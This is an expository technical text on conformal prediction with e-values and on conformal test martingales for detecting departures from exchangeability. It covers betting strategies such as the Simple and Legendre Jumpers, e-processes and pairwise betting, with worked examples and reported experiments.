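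A data-dependent level also lets the user fix the size of the set. To get exactly three labels, the user keeps the three with the smallest e-values and reports the level as 1 divided by the fourth smallest. If the e-values are 0.2, 0.9, 1.5, 8 and 20, the set contains the first three labels at level 1/8. If the fourth e-value had been 1.6, the level would have been about 0.63, and the guarantee would have been weak. The user can therefore see from the level how hard the case was. Gauthier and colleagues developed this approach in earlier work, where they estimate the coverage by leaving out one calibration point at a time.

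### An experiment with adaptive levels

Gauthier and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to choose the level for each case. They use an image classifier with 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. An image's score for a label is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to that label. They use only 100 images for calibration.

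The network sees the sum of the calibration scores and the new image's scores for all ten labels, and returns a level. Its training examples come from the calibration set itself, with each image in turn playing the part of the new case. The network learns to minimize

(size of the prediction set) + λ × (level),

where the user chooses λ. A large λ penalizes high levels and so leads to larger sets with better coverage.

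The researchers compare this adaptive method with two others. One uses the same e-values at a fixed level equal to the average level that the network chose. The other uses p-values at that same fixed level. The figures are average set sizes on 100 test images, averaged again over five calibration sets:

| Method | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-values, adaptive level | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
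| E-values, fixed level | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| P-values, fixed level | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.18 |

Adapting the level reduced the average set size by 4% to 15% compared with fixed-level e-values. The standard deviations over the five runs are between 0.10 and 0.29, as large as most of these differences, so the evidence for the smaller reductions is weak. At a fixed level, the e-value sets were 31% to 63% larger than the p-value sets, and the adaptive e-value sets were still at least 25% larger.

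Size alone does not show which method is better. An average size of 0.96 means that at least 4% of the p-value sets were empty, and an empty set never contains the true label. The larger e-value sets probably had more coverage than their level required, because Markov's inequality is usually loose. The p-value method also used the level chosen by the adaptive method, and Gauthier and colleagues object that it has no principled way to choose a level itself.

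Their method can target a chosen average set size by adjusting λ. With a target of 2 labels, the average was 2.00 in training and 2.07 on test images. They concede that someone with a history of similar prediction tasks could use that history to work out a good level, and that ordinary p-values may then be preferable. The case for e-values is strongest when there is little past experience.

### Batches, groups and disputed labels

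Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's 2025 paper extended conformal e-prediction to calibration data that arrive in batches. Suppose each batch contains fresh calibration data and one new case, whose true label is revealed before the next batch arrives. Suppose also that each batch is exchangeable given everything that came before it. The user can multiply the e-values of the true labels so far, and exclude a candidate label for the new case when its e-value times this product reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability that any true label is ever excluded is at most 5%. If the user instead built a separate 95% set for each batch, the chance of at least one miss over 20 independent batches could be 64%.

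This protection tends to make the prediction sets larger over time. True labels usually have e-values below 1, so the product tends to shrink. After ten batches in which each true label had an e-value of 0.8, the product is 0.11, and a false label is excluded only if its e-value is at least about 186, so the later sets may contain almost every label.

E-values also make it easier to give separate guarantees to overlapping groups, such as men, women and Europeans in Vovk's example. If the scores of all the Europeans in the bag average at most 1, the e-value of a new European's true label has an expected value of at most 1, because each European in the bag is equally likely to be the new case. Dividing each person's score by the largest average among that person's groups achieves this for all three groups at once. Researchers have recently achieved the same kind of guarantee for p-values, but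 Vovk considers the e-value version much simpler and more natural.

E-values can also be used when labels are in dispute. If several experts disagree about a calibration image, the user can compute an e-value under each opinion and average the results. Koning and van Meer list this among the applications that Gauthier and colleagues developed.

### Fuzzy prediction sets

Vovk remarks that conformal prediction is usually presented as a way to produce prediction sets. Koning and van Meer suggest reporting the e-values instead. They call the full list of e-values a fuzzy prediction set, because it excludes each label at its own level, 1 divided by that label's e-value. An ordinary 95% set is the special case where every label has an e-value of either 0 or 20.

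They illustrate this with FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters with 62 possible labels, made up of the digits and the upper- and lower-case letters. For one image of a "d", a graded rule that limits e-values to 1,000 gave roughly the following sets:

| Level | Graded rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | d | d, 0, G, b |
| 0.00125 up to 0.01 | d, 0, G, b | d, 0, G, b |
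| 0.001 up to 0.00125 | d, 0, G, b, J, a | d, 0, G, b |
| below 0.001 | all 62 characters | all 62 characters |

The graded rule singles out the correct letter at level 0.01, which the all-or-nothing rule cannot do at any level. But it gives the set of four characters only down to level 0.00125, while the all-or-nothing rule gives it down to 0.001. This example uses a single image, so it doesn't show how often the trade-off is worthwhile.

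The user's preferences determine the shape of the e-values. Koning and van Meer represent these preferences by a utility function, which measures how much each additional amount of evidence is worth. Most research on e-values maximizes their expected logarithm, which suits a bettor who reinvests winnings over many rounds, but a prediction about one image has only one round. For the same "d", the logarithmic rule gave very strong evidence against characters such as 9 and R, but its prediction sets contained at least 13 characters at every level below 0.1. Strong evidence against some candidates might help a doctor who wants to rule out implausible diseases, but it helps little in reading a letter. Replacing the logarithm with a utility that tolerates more risk amounts to raising the scores to a higher power, as in the calibration example. Which utility suits which task is still an open question.

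Fuzzy sets can also be used directly to make decisions. For example, suppose that sending a patient home would incur a loss of 10 if the illness is a minor infection and 1,000 if it is a serious one, and that the e-values against these diagnoses are 0.5 and 100. Dividing each loss by its e-value gives 20 and 10, and B is the larger of the two. The loss under the true diagnosis, divided by B, never exceeds the true diagnosis's e-value, so the expected value of this ratio is at most 1. The weight given to the serious infection falls gradually as the evidence against it grows, whereas an ordinary prediction set would either ignore it or give it full weight, depending on which side of the threshold it fell. The loss in a single case can still exceed B. If the patient does have the serious infection, the loss is 50 times B, and the guarantee is only that such cases are rare enough for the ratio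 to average at most 1.

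## How does a conformal test martingale detect a break in exchangeability?

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability and uses p-values to test candidate labels. Once the true labels arrive, their p-values can be used to test exchangeability itself. A conformal test martingale does this by betting against the uniformity of these p-values, one observation at a time. If its capital grows large, that is evidence that the data are not exchangeable.

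### From observations to capital

Each round of the bet has four steps:

1. The bettor chooses a betting function f, which is never negative and has an area of exactly 1 under it between 0 and 1.
2. A new observation arrives with its label. The algorithm adds it to all the earlier ones and computes a nonconformity score for each.
3. The algorithm computes the smoothed p-value p of the new observation from these scores.
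4. The bettor's capital is multiplied by f(p).

The calibrator 0.5/√p is one such betting function. Here is what it does to a capital of 1 over five p-values:

| p-value | Multiplier 0.5/√p | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.58 | 3.95 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.95 |
| 0.02 | 3.54 | 13.98 |
| 0.64 | 0.63 | 8.73 |

This bet gains when p is below 0.25 and loses when p is above it. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches 14 is at most 1/14, by Ville's inequality.

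Step 2 is slow for long streams because every score may change when a new observation arrives. In *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) instead score each observation once, against a fixed training set. They still compute each p-value by comparing the new score with the earlier ones.

### Why the game is fair

The bets are fair because exchangeable data give independent and uniform p-values. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) sketches a proof that works backwards in time, assuming we know the N observations but not their order.

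1. Each observation is equally likely to have come last, so the last smoothed p-value is uniform.
2. This person now learns which observation came last, which settles the last p-value. The other N − 1 are still in random order, so the p-value before it is also uniform, whatever the last one was.
3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

Each p-value is therefore uniform given all the later ones, so the p-values are independent. The proof requires a symmetric score. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the newest p-value then doesn't depend on the order of the earlier observations, which is the only thing the previous p-value depends on.

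Suppose three exchangeable observations have the scores 1, 2 and 3, in an unknown order. The second score can have either of two ranks among the first two, and the third can have any of three ranks among all three. Each of the six combinations of ranks comes from exactly one of the six possible orders, which are equally likely, so the combinations are equally likely too.

The next p-value is uniform given the earlier ones, so the expected value of f(p) is the area under f, which is 1. The game therefore stays fair even if the bettor chooses f based on earlier p-values. The capital also behaves the same way under every exchangeable distribution, so a user can study it by giving the bettor uniform random numbers instead of p-values, as *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out.

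A bettor who keeps betting can lose nearly all their capital even in a fair game. If the p-values are uniform, a bettor using the function 0.5/√p loses money three times out of four, and only rare large wins keep the average multiplier at 1. The natural logarithm of the capital falls by about 0.19 per observation on average, so after 100 observations the capital is typically about 4 × 10⁻⁹ of its starting value.

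### The best bet

Suppose that after some change the p-values have a density ρ that is not uniform, and that the bettor knows it. The capital is a product of multipliers, so its logarithm is a sum, and over a long run it grows at the average rate ∫ρ log f. Vovk shows that the best choice is f = ρ. Because log x is never more than x − 1,

∫ρ log f − ∫ρ log ρ = ∫ρ log(f/ρ) ≤ ∫ρ(f/ρ − 1) = ∫f − ∫ρ = 0.

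Therefore, no betting function makes capital grow faster on average than ρ does. Using ρ as the betting function is a version of Kelly betting, a strategy gamblers use for horse races. If ρ is uniform, the best betting function is the constant 1, which means not betting.

For example, suppose 80% of p-values are below 0.5. The Kelly bet multiplies the capital by 1.6 when a p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.4 when it is above. At its average growth rate, the capital grows a hundredfold in about 24 observations. A more cautious bettor with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 needs about 25, so betting slightly too cautiously barely slows growth. A bolder bettor with multipliers of 1.9 and 0.1 needs about 87. A bettor who stakes everything on p-values below 0.5 doubles the capital each time until the first p-value above 0.5, then loses it all. This bet has the highest expected capital, but an 89% chance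 of bankruptcy within ten observations.

### Betting without knowing the density

In practice the bettor doesn't know ρ. He can divide his capital among many betting functions, and the combined bet is fair because each function is fair. The usual choice is the family of calibrators κp^(κ−1), where smaller values of κ stake more on very small p-values. (The exponent appears as 1 − κ in Vovk's review, but the area under that function is not 1.) The "simple mixture" spreads the initial capital evenly over all values of κ.

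After the first four p-values in the table, the best value of κ is about 0.37, which would have multiplied the capital by 17, while the mixture multiplies it by 8. The bettor gives up about half of the best possible gain but doesn't have to guess κ.

Every function in this family decreases as p grows, so the mixture gains only if many p-values are small. In *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012) instead estimate the density of the past p-values and use the estimate as the next betting function. The martingale can then grow when the p-values cluster anywhere between 0 and 1. They prove that if the p-values settle into a stable distribution and the estimate converges to its density, in the long run the capital grows at least as fast as with any fixed betting function.

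The theorem doesn't cover how long the bettor must wait. Fedorova and colleagues tried both methods on the USPS dataset of handwritten digits from US postal codes. The simple mixture ended with a capital of 2.0 × 10¹⁰, and the density estimate with 3.9 × 10⁸. On a second dataset, of satellite measurements, they found the more flexible density estimate necessary.

A histogram is a simple way to estimate the density. Vovk divides the interval into B bins and puts C dummy p-values into each, so that no bin is ever empty. If nᵢ of the n past p-values fell in bin i, the betting function on that bin is

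(C + nᵢ) / (C + n/B).

Suppose B = C = 10 and 25 of the last 100 p-values fell in the top bin. The multiplier for that bin is (10 + 25)/(10 + 10) = 1.75, and for a bin that received no real p-values it is 0.5.

A bettor can also bet on whether a p-value p is at most some threshold a. The bet in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) multiplies the capital by 1 + θ(1 − a) if p is at most a, and by 1 − θa otherwise, where the stake θ may be negative. If the share of p-values below some threshold differs from what uniformity implies, a small enough stake with the right sign makes the capital grow.

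### Postal digits and absences from work

Vovk tested 9,298 USPS digits in their original order, using the nearest-neighbour score for digits. He refined the simple mixture by letting κ change over time and letting the bettor skip some observations. The refined strategy's capital rose from 1 to 4.71 × 10¹⁸, while the simple mixture's reached 2.18 × 10¹⁰. When Vovk shuffled the digits and ran the refined strategy again, its final capital was 0.0142.

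The shuffled run is a good control because it uses the same images in a different order. A conventional test on the scores also rejects exchangeability, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, but it requires the whole dataset. The running bet gave a warning much earlier, and Vovk judges that retraining a digit classifier would have been clearly desirable after about the 2,400th image. Researchers already knew that these digits were not exchangeable, so the experiment measures how strongly the method reacts to a known departure.

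Vovk's second dataset contains 740 records of absences at a Brazilian courier company between 2007 and 2010. He used each employee's age, education and number of children as the object, and disciplinary failure as the label. This time the p-values tended to be too large, so new records looked more ordinary than they should under exchangeability. A bet on small p-values would tend to lose. The histogram bettor, with B = C = 10, ended with a capital of 100.50, compared with 0.00841 after the records were shuffled.

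A capital above 100 is decisive evidence on the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, but this result is much less impressive than the one for digits. A manager watching the capital would have seen no warning until about the 650th record, seven eighths of the way through the data. Vovk also had to choose, among other things, the attributes and the number of bins. A variant with two more attributes, a different score and 20 bins ended with a capital of 3,446.75. Like the result from the most favourable data split, the best result from several variants is not a valid e-value.

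### The Simple Jumper

A histogram that gives equal weight to all past p-values adapts slowly. If a change comes after 5,000 uniform p-values, the next 100 hardly alter the histogram. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a quicker method called the Simple Jumper. It divides the capital equally among three accounts:

- The first bets on small p-values, with the multiplier 1.5 − p.
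- The second doesn't bet.
- The third bets on large p-values, with the multiplier 0.5 + p.

Before each observation, the bettor takes 1% of the money from every account, a percentage called the jumping rate, and shares it equally among the three. This keeps some money in the losing accounts in case the p-values later move the other way.

Suppose the first three p-values are all 0.1. Each one multiplies the three accounts by 1.4, 1 and 0.6 respectively, so the total stays at 1 after the first observation. Because the first account then holds more than the third, the total rises to about 1.11 after the second observation and 1.32 after the third. The bets are mild, since no account can grow by more than half in one step. Even if every p-value were 0, the total would take 15 observations to reach 100.

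### The Legendre Jumper

The Simple Jumper detects a change in the average p-value. If p-values move towards both ends of the interval at once, the average may stay at 0.5, and neither betting account gains. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, extends the method to such changes with shifted Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The betting functions are

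f(p) = 1 + εPₖ(p),

where Pₖ is the polynomial of degree k, and each account has its own value of ε, from −1/2 to 1/2. The area under every Pₖ is zero for k of 1 or more, so the area under f is 1. Degree 1 is P₁(p) = 2p − 1, which gives the Simple Jumper again, now with five accounts. Degree 2 is P₂(p) = 6p² − 6p + 1. With ε = 1/2, it gives a multiplier of 1.5 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle.

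Hallberg Szabadváry simulated p-values with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.156, compared with 0.083 for uniform ones. The degree-1 bettor lost money, while the degree-2 bettor's capital grew exponentially.

A bettor can multiply functions of several degrees together to look for several kinds of change at once. But five values of ε for each of four degrees make 625 combinations, and each gets only 1/625 of the money that changes accounts at each step. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this the jumping tax. His "variational" version avoids it by running a separate jumper for each degree, with 20 accounts in all, and combining their average values of ε into one bet.

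He tested these methods on 6,497 wines, with a quality grade as the label and 11 chemical measurements as the object. The bettors started after 1,599 wines and bet on the remaining 4,898. The table gives the final capital as a power of ten, so that 2 means 100:

| Order of the wines | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degrees 1–3, product | Degrees 1–3, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −18.4 | −19.1 |
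| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 40.5 | 38.3 |
| Original | 56.2 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 88.9 |

Combining three degrees beat using degree 1 alone in all three unshuffled orders, and the variational version did nearly as well as the full product. Degree 2 did badly on its own because the average p-value also changed, and degree 2 cannot bet on that change.

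By Hallberg Szabadváry's figures, degree 1 lost all but a few billionths of its capital on shuffled data, and the combined methods ended near 10⁻¹⁹. These losses are large, though he describes them as modest. If a change came at that point, a combined bettor would have to multiply the remaining money by about 10²¹ to reach 100.

He reduces this problem with a composite version, which splits the capital equally among jumpers with five jumping rates from 0.0001 to 1. At a rate of 1, the accounts become equal again before every bet, so their gains and losses cancel and this fifth of the capital never changes. It keeps the total from falling below 0.2 but can't help detect a later change. The jumper with the lowest rate can, because for degree 1 its non-betting account still holds at least two thirds of its initial money after 4,898 observations. On the wines in their original order, the composite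 variational bettor reached about 10¹⁰⁰.

These enormous final values exaggerate the practical benefit of adding degree 2. In another experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry trained a model on white wines and then switched to red ones, over 1,000 random splits of the data. Adding degree 2 to degree 1 lowered the median number of red wines before the capital reached 100 by only three, from 86 to 83. For a threshold of a million, the median fell from 165 to 141.

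### What decides how quickly the capital grows

The choice of score can matter far more than the choice of betting function. Vovk, Petej and colleagues also switched from white to red wines, and kept the Simple Jumper while they varied the score. These are the median numbers of red wines before the capital reached 100:

| Score | Red wines needed |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 |
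| Error of a neural network, with its sign | 55 |
| Absolute error of the same network | 88 |
| Error of support vector regression, with its sign | 156 |
| Absolute error of the same regression | 720 |

In the last case, at least a quarter of the runs never reached 100 within the 1,000 red wines. Absolute errors discard the direction of a mistake, so they miss much of the evidence when a model starts to err mostly in one direction. The distance score was the fastest, but it ignores labels and predictions. It would also react to unfamiliar wines that the model predicts well, whereas scores based on errors would not. Vovk and colleagues consider it reasonable not to react in that case, because the model needs no retraining.

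The betting function matters too. Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, simulated 10,000 zeros and ones, with the probability of a 1 rising from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through. He estimated that the best achievable result was about 10²⁵⁹. A conformal bettor who knew both probabilities and the time of the change reached 10²⁵⁶, so betting on conformal p-values lost very little in this case, which fits the results on upper conformal probability. A bettor without this knowledge, who tried many two-level betting functions, reached 10¹⁹⁵, and the Simple Jumper ended well below that.

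The same example shows why the capital's growth slows after a change. Each new observation is added to the data that later ones are compared with, so the new behaviour gradually becomes normal. Just after the change, 10% of past observations are 1s, and the best bettor's capital grows tenfold about every 7 observations. By the end, 25% are 1s, and tenfold growth takes about 43 observations. In some of the wine experiments, growth stopped altogether.

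*ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (Eliades and Papadopoulos, 2024) distinguishes sudden changes from gradual ones and from the return of an earlier pattern. Sudden changes are the easiest to detect because the first new observations stand out most. Gradual changes are harder to detect because the new behaviour enters the comparison data before it becomes pronounced, and returning patterns are harder because those data already contain them. Hallberg Szabadváry recommends a high jumping rate for abrupt changes and a low one for slow drift.

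Some changes affect only the relation between successive observations. In *Conformal testing*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021) simulated a sequence of zeros and ones in which each observation repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. In the long run, half the observations are 1s and the individual p-values are close to uniform, so a histogram of them would not reveal the dependence. The Simple Jumper performed poorly on this sequence. But small p-values tend to follow small ones, and a strategy that bets on this pattern succeeded. It multiplies the capital by 1.8 if the next p-value falls in the same half of the interval [0, 1] as the last, and by 0.2 if it does not. The bet was designed for the exact probabilities in the simulation, so its success shows that the p-values contain evidence against exchangeability, but not that a bettor who didn't know those probabilities would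 find it.

### Changes that leave the p-values uniform

No betting function can detect a change that leaves the p-values independent and uniform. Volkhonskiy and colleagues mention the simplest case, a change that happened before the first observation. All the observations then come from the new distribution and are exchangeable. To detect such a change, the bettor needs reference data from before it.

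A conformal test martingale can also miss a change because of its score function. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) considers independent observations and a score function fixed in advance. If a change in the observations leaves the distribution of their scores the same, the scores are still IID, so the p-values are still independent and uniform. The capital then behaves as it would without the change, however large the change is and however long the bettor waits.

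For example, suppose a model's forecasts of hospital admissions have always been too high, by between 1 and 10 patients a day. One day they become too low, by amounts with the same distribution. If the score is the absolute error, its distribution hasn't changed, so no bet on the p-values has a positive expected gain. The hospital, however, now has too few staff instead of too many. A score that keeps the sign of the error would reveal the change within days.

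Running separate bettors on several scores reduces this risk, but each bettor then needs a higher threshold. With ten bettors and a threshold of 1,000 for each, the probability that any of them ever reaches it on exchangeable data is at most 1%. A single bettor has the same guarantee with a threshold of 100.

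## Why must the bettor ignore part of the data, and what are the alternatives?

A conformal bettor sees only p-values, so he can miss a change if the score is poor. Betting directly on the next observation, using the whole record, doesn't solve this problem when the null hypothesis is exchangeability, because no such bet can make money, even if the observations are only zeros and ones.

### No fair bet on the next bit

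Suppose a bettor holds capital S after some sequence of bits. He will hold a if the next bit is 1 and b if it is 0. The null hypothesis includes every coin, and a coin that lands 1 with probability p does so whatever came before. The bet is fair for this coin if

pa + (1 − p)b = S.

This must hold for every p between 0 and 1. The left-hand side varies with p unless a = b, so a and b both equal S and the capital never changes.

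Letting the bettor throw money away does not help. The left-hand side can then be less than S, but never more. It approaches a as p approaches 1 and b as p approaches 0, so neither a nor b can exceed S, and his capital can never rise.

However long the record of past outcomes, a bet on the next one must be fair under every coin in the null hypothesis. Suppose the bettor is offered even odds on a 1 after 99 zeros. The null hypothesis still includes a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.999, and with that coin he would expect to nearly double his stake. The bet is therefore not allowed, even though this coin would almost never produce 99 zeros, because a martingale must be fair after every history, including very improbable ones.

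### Fork-convexity

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, explain the obstacle geometrically. In an ordinary mixture of coins, Reality picks one coin at the start and tosses it forever. If Reality instead tosses one coin, looks at the result, and picks another coin for the next toss, the process forks at that point and continues under a different distribution. A set of distributions is fork-convex if it contains every distribution that such switching can produce.

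A bettor's capital is a supermartingale if no coin gives it a positive expected gain on the next toss. Because this condition applies to each toss separately, it still holds when Reality switches coins between tosses. Ramdas and colleagues prove that switching coins can approximate every distribution on binary sequences. For example, Reality can approximate the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... by alternating between a coin that almost always lands 0 and one that almost always lands 1. A supermartingale that has no positive expected gain under any coin therefore has none under any source, including those the bettor hopes to detect.

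He can escape by using less information or by accepting a weaker condition than fairness at every step.

### Betting on p-values alone

A filtration is the information available at each time. Conformal test martingales are fair in a reduced filtration, which contains the past p-values but not the observations.

Two tosses of a fair coin, with each bit as its own nonconformity score, show how much this matters. The first smoothed p-value is the random number θ, so it contains no information about the first bit. The second p-value is at most 1/2 with probability 3/4 if the first bit was 0, and with probability 1/4 if it was 1. A bettor who has seen only the first p-value averages these probabilities to 1/2, so a bet that doubles his money when the second p-value is at most 1/2 and loses it otherwise is fair to him. A bettor who has seen the first bit could always choose the more likely side,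 and a starting capital of 1 would grow to an expected 1.5 even though the coin is fair.

The random tie-breaking conceals the first bit. Without it, the p-values are not exactly uniform and the bettor's capital is only a supermartingale. But the randomness also means that two analysts who use the same data and strategy can end with different capital.

The reduced filtration also restricts when the user may stop. Suppose the bettor, seeing only p-values, always stakes everything on the second p-value being at most 1/2. A user who can see the bits stops the game before this bet if the first bit is 1, and otherwise lets the bet go ahead. The expected final capital is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, so the final capital is not an e-value. It would be an e-value under any stopping rule that used only the p-values.

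This is a serious restriction for an operator who reads the raw data all day, but it does not affect alarms at a fixed threshold. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 20, and stopping early can only make the operator miss the moment when it does. The false-alarm probability therefore stays at or below 5%, provided nobody uses the raw data to change the bets.

### One game for every coin

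Ramdas and colleagues keep all the data and give up fairness at every step. They use an e-process, which must have an expected value of at most 1 whenever the user stops, but may have a positive expected gain along the way. Their construction is

R = (probability of the data under an alternative) / (highest probability of the data under any coin).

To see that R is valid, suppose the true coin lands 1 with probability p. The capital of a bettor who tested only this coin would be the alternative's probability of the data divided by this coin's. This capital is a test martingale. R has the same numerator and a denominator at least as large, so it never exceeds this capital. The expected value of R is therefore at most 1 at every stopping time, including those that depend on the raw data. In betting terms, Skeptic plays a separate game against each coin and may report only his lowest capital.

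Suppose the alternative is that the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and each later bit differs from the last with probability 0.9. This alternative gives the ten bits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 probability 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.194. Among all coins, a fair one gives these bits the highest probability, 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 198.

The first two bits show how R avoids the impossibility argument. After the first bit, R is 0.5/1 = 0.5. The denominator is 1 because a coin that always lands that way fits the bit perfectly. If the second bit differs from the first, R becomes 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, and if it is the same, R becomes 0.05. With a fair coin, the expected value of R after two bits is 0.925. This is above 0.5, so R is not a supermartingale, but it is below 1.

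A user who doesn't know the figure 0.9 can average over alternatives. Ramdas and colleagues average over all first-order Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each bit depend only on the one before. On the ten bits above, their formula gives about 34 instead of 198. Over t observations, averaging makes R smaller by a factor of roughly t than using the chain that fits best in hindsight. If the bits come from a chain that is not IID and cannot get stuck on one value, the evidence against IID grows exponentially, so R eventually passes any threshold.

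The alternative must still resemble the actual data. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ... is completely predictable, but R goes to zero because each bit is followed by 0 and by 1 equally often. A version that uses the previous two bits would detect the pattern. The numerator can also come from any program that announces a probability for each bit before seeing it. But no test can detect every departure. If the first toss has probability 0.1 of landing 1 and all later tosses have probability 0.2, one bit is too little evidence to detect the difference.

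The standard way to test a hypothesis made up of many distributions is to reject it only after rejecting each of them. Reporting the lowest capital over all coins is an example of this approach. Vovk (2024), in *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing*, shows that the approach fully covers conformal testing only if the tester may forget some of the data.

### Shuffled data and large observation spaces

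The e-process is valid for exchangeable sequences that could continue forever, because those are mixtures of IID coin tosses. It need not be valid for a shuffled dataset, which is exchangeable but, as Vovk and colleagues point out, not IID. For a random shuffle of five 0s and five 1s, the e-process with the 0.9 alternative has an expected value of about 2.6 after ten bits, while validity requires at most 1. Conformal test martingales remain valid for shuffled data.

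For a fixed number of observations, Vovk (2023), in *Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives*, replaces the best coin with a random ordering of the observed bits. The e-value is then

(number of orderings) × (alternative's probability of the observed order, given the number of 1s).

Five 0s and five 1s have 252 orderings. The 0.9 alternative assigns probability 0.651 to getting five 1s and 0.194 to the alternating sequence above. The e-value is 252 × 0.194/0.651, or about 75. It is valid for shuffled data, but only if the bettor waits for all ten bits.

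Vovk also averages over Markov chains. He tested the resulting e-values on 100,000 simulated sequences of 20 bits, in which each bit repeated the previous one with probability 0.9, and their geometric mean was about 17. With 400 bits and a repetition probability of 0.6, the geometric mean was about 270.

The e-process has a more basic difficulty with images or documents. If ten observations are all different, the best IID distribution gives each a probability of 1/10. To gain anything, the bettor would need an alternative that predicts each exact image in advance with a typical probability above 1/10. This is infeasible for measurements on a continuous scale. Ramdas and colleagues extend their method only to small, finite sets of values.

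### Betting on the order of a pair

Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, hide much less from the bettor than conformal testing does. The observations arrive in pairs, and each round has three moves:

1. The bettor learns which two observations make up the next pair, but not their order. He also knows everything from earlier pairs.
2. If the two are different, he bets on the order.
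3. He learns the order, and his capital changes.

Under exchangeability, both orders have probability 1/2, whatever came before. This probability doesn't depend on the coin's unknown bias, so every bet on the order has an exact price. The optimal multiplier for an order is twice its probability under the alternative. In practice, the bettor estimates this probability from the earlier data.

On the ten alternating bits, a bettor who assumes the 0.9 alternative has no reason to prefer either order for the first pair. The second pair consists of a 0 and a 1, and follows a 1. The alternative gives the order 0, 1 a probability proportional to 0.9 × 0.9, and the order 1, 0 a probability proportional to 0.1 × 0.9. The first order therefore has probability 0.9, and the bettor multiplies his capital by 1.8. The same happens with the remaining three pairs, so he ends with 1.8⁴, or about 10.5. This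 is far less than 198, but the method also works for images and continuous measurements, since it needs only the relative probability of two orders.

The user may look at all the raw data and stop for any reason, as long as the current pair is complete. Larger groups give the bettor more to bet on but give the user fewer chances to stop. The user also cannot run one game on the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), and so on, run another on (2, 3), (4, 5), and so on, and stop when the average capital looks good, because, as Saha and Ramdas explain, each game requires ignorance of something that the other reveals.

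### Multiplying conformal e-values

Another possible method is to multiply conformal e-values as they arrive and treat the product as capital, but this product is not a martingale in general, even though each e-value has an expected value of 1. *Conformal e-testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2020) shows this and also that the product can violate Ville's inequality arbitrarily badly.

The counterexample uses an e-predictor that stakes everything on 1s. As long as all the bits are 0, every e-value is 1. If the first 1 comes at observation n, it receives the entire score of n, so the product jumps to n. Now suppose the bits are IID and each is 1 with probability 0.0001. A 1 is certain to come eventually, and with probability at least 99% it comes after at least 99 zeros, so the product reaches 100. Ville's inequality would allow this with probability at most 1%. The next 0 has an e-value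 of 0 and reduces the product to 0, but by then the test has already raised a false alarm.

The product of all N e-values is itself an e-value if N is fixed in advance. For example, a user who commits to looking only after 1,000 observations may report the product as one. The proof works backwards from the last observation, like the proof that conformal p-values are independent. Given the later observations and the bag of earlier ones, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the product does too. For binary data of a fixed length, Vovk and colleagues prove that averages of such products can detect whatever any other test can, up to a factor of N. The same factor applies to conformal test martingales.

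*Conformal e-prediction for change detection* (Vovk, 2020), an early version of this work, compares conformal e-testing with conformal test martingales. Conformal e-testing needs no random tie-breaking and does not require converting the evidence into a p-value. But with a conformal test martingale, the bettor can adapt the next bet to the earlier p-values, while a conformal e-value cannot depend on the order of the earlier data.

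### Comparing the methods

| Method | Suitable data | Random tie-breaking | When the user may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal test martingale | Any | Needed for exact fairness | By any rule that uses only the p-values |
| E-process | Few possible values | None | By any rule |
| Pairwise betting | Any | None | By any rule, after a complete pair |
| Product of conformal e-values | Any | None | At a time fixed in advance |

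Proven growth rates make it possible to compare the power of the e-process and pairwise betting. The next table follows from the theorems of Ramdas and colleagues and of Saha and Ramdas. It gives the number of bits each method needs, in the long run, to multiply its evidence by ten when each bit differs from the last with a fixed probability:

| Probability of a change | E-process | Pairwise betting |
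|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 114 | 381 |
| 0.4 | 114 | 572 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 125 |

Pairwise betting is slowest, relative to the e-process, when bits tend to repeat. With a change probability of 0.1, nine pairs in ten contain two equal bits, so the bettor cannot bet on them. Betting on groups of three instead of pairs reduces the 125 bits to about 60.

Saha and Ramdas simulated these four sources ten times each. The e-process did better than pairwise betting, and pairwise betting did better than the conformal method on three of the four. They add that nobody has proved a growth rate for conformal testing. However, they used the Simple Jumper as their conformal bettor, which is a poor choice for data of this kind.

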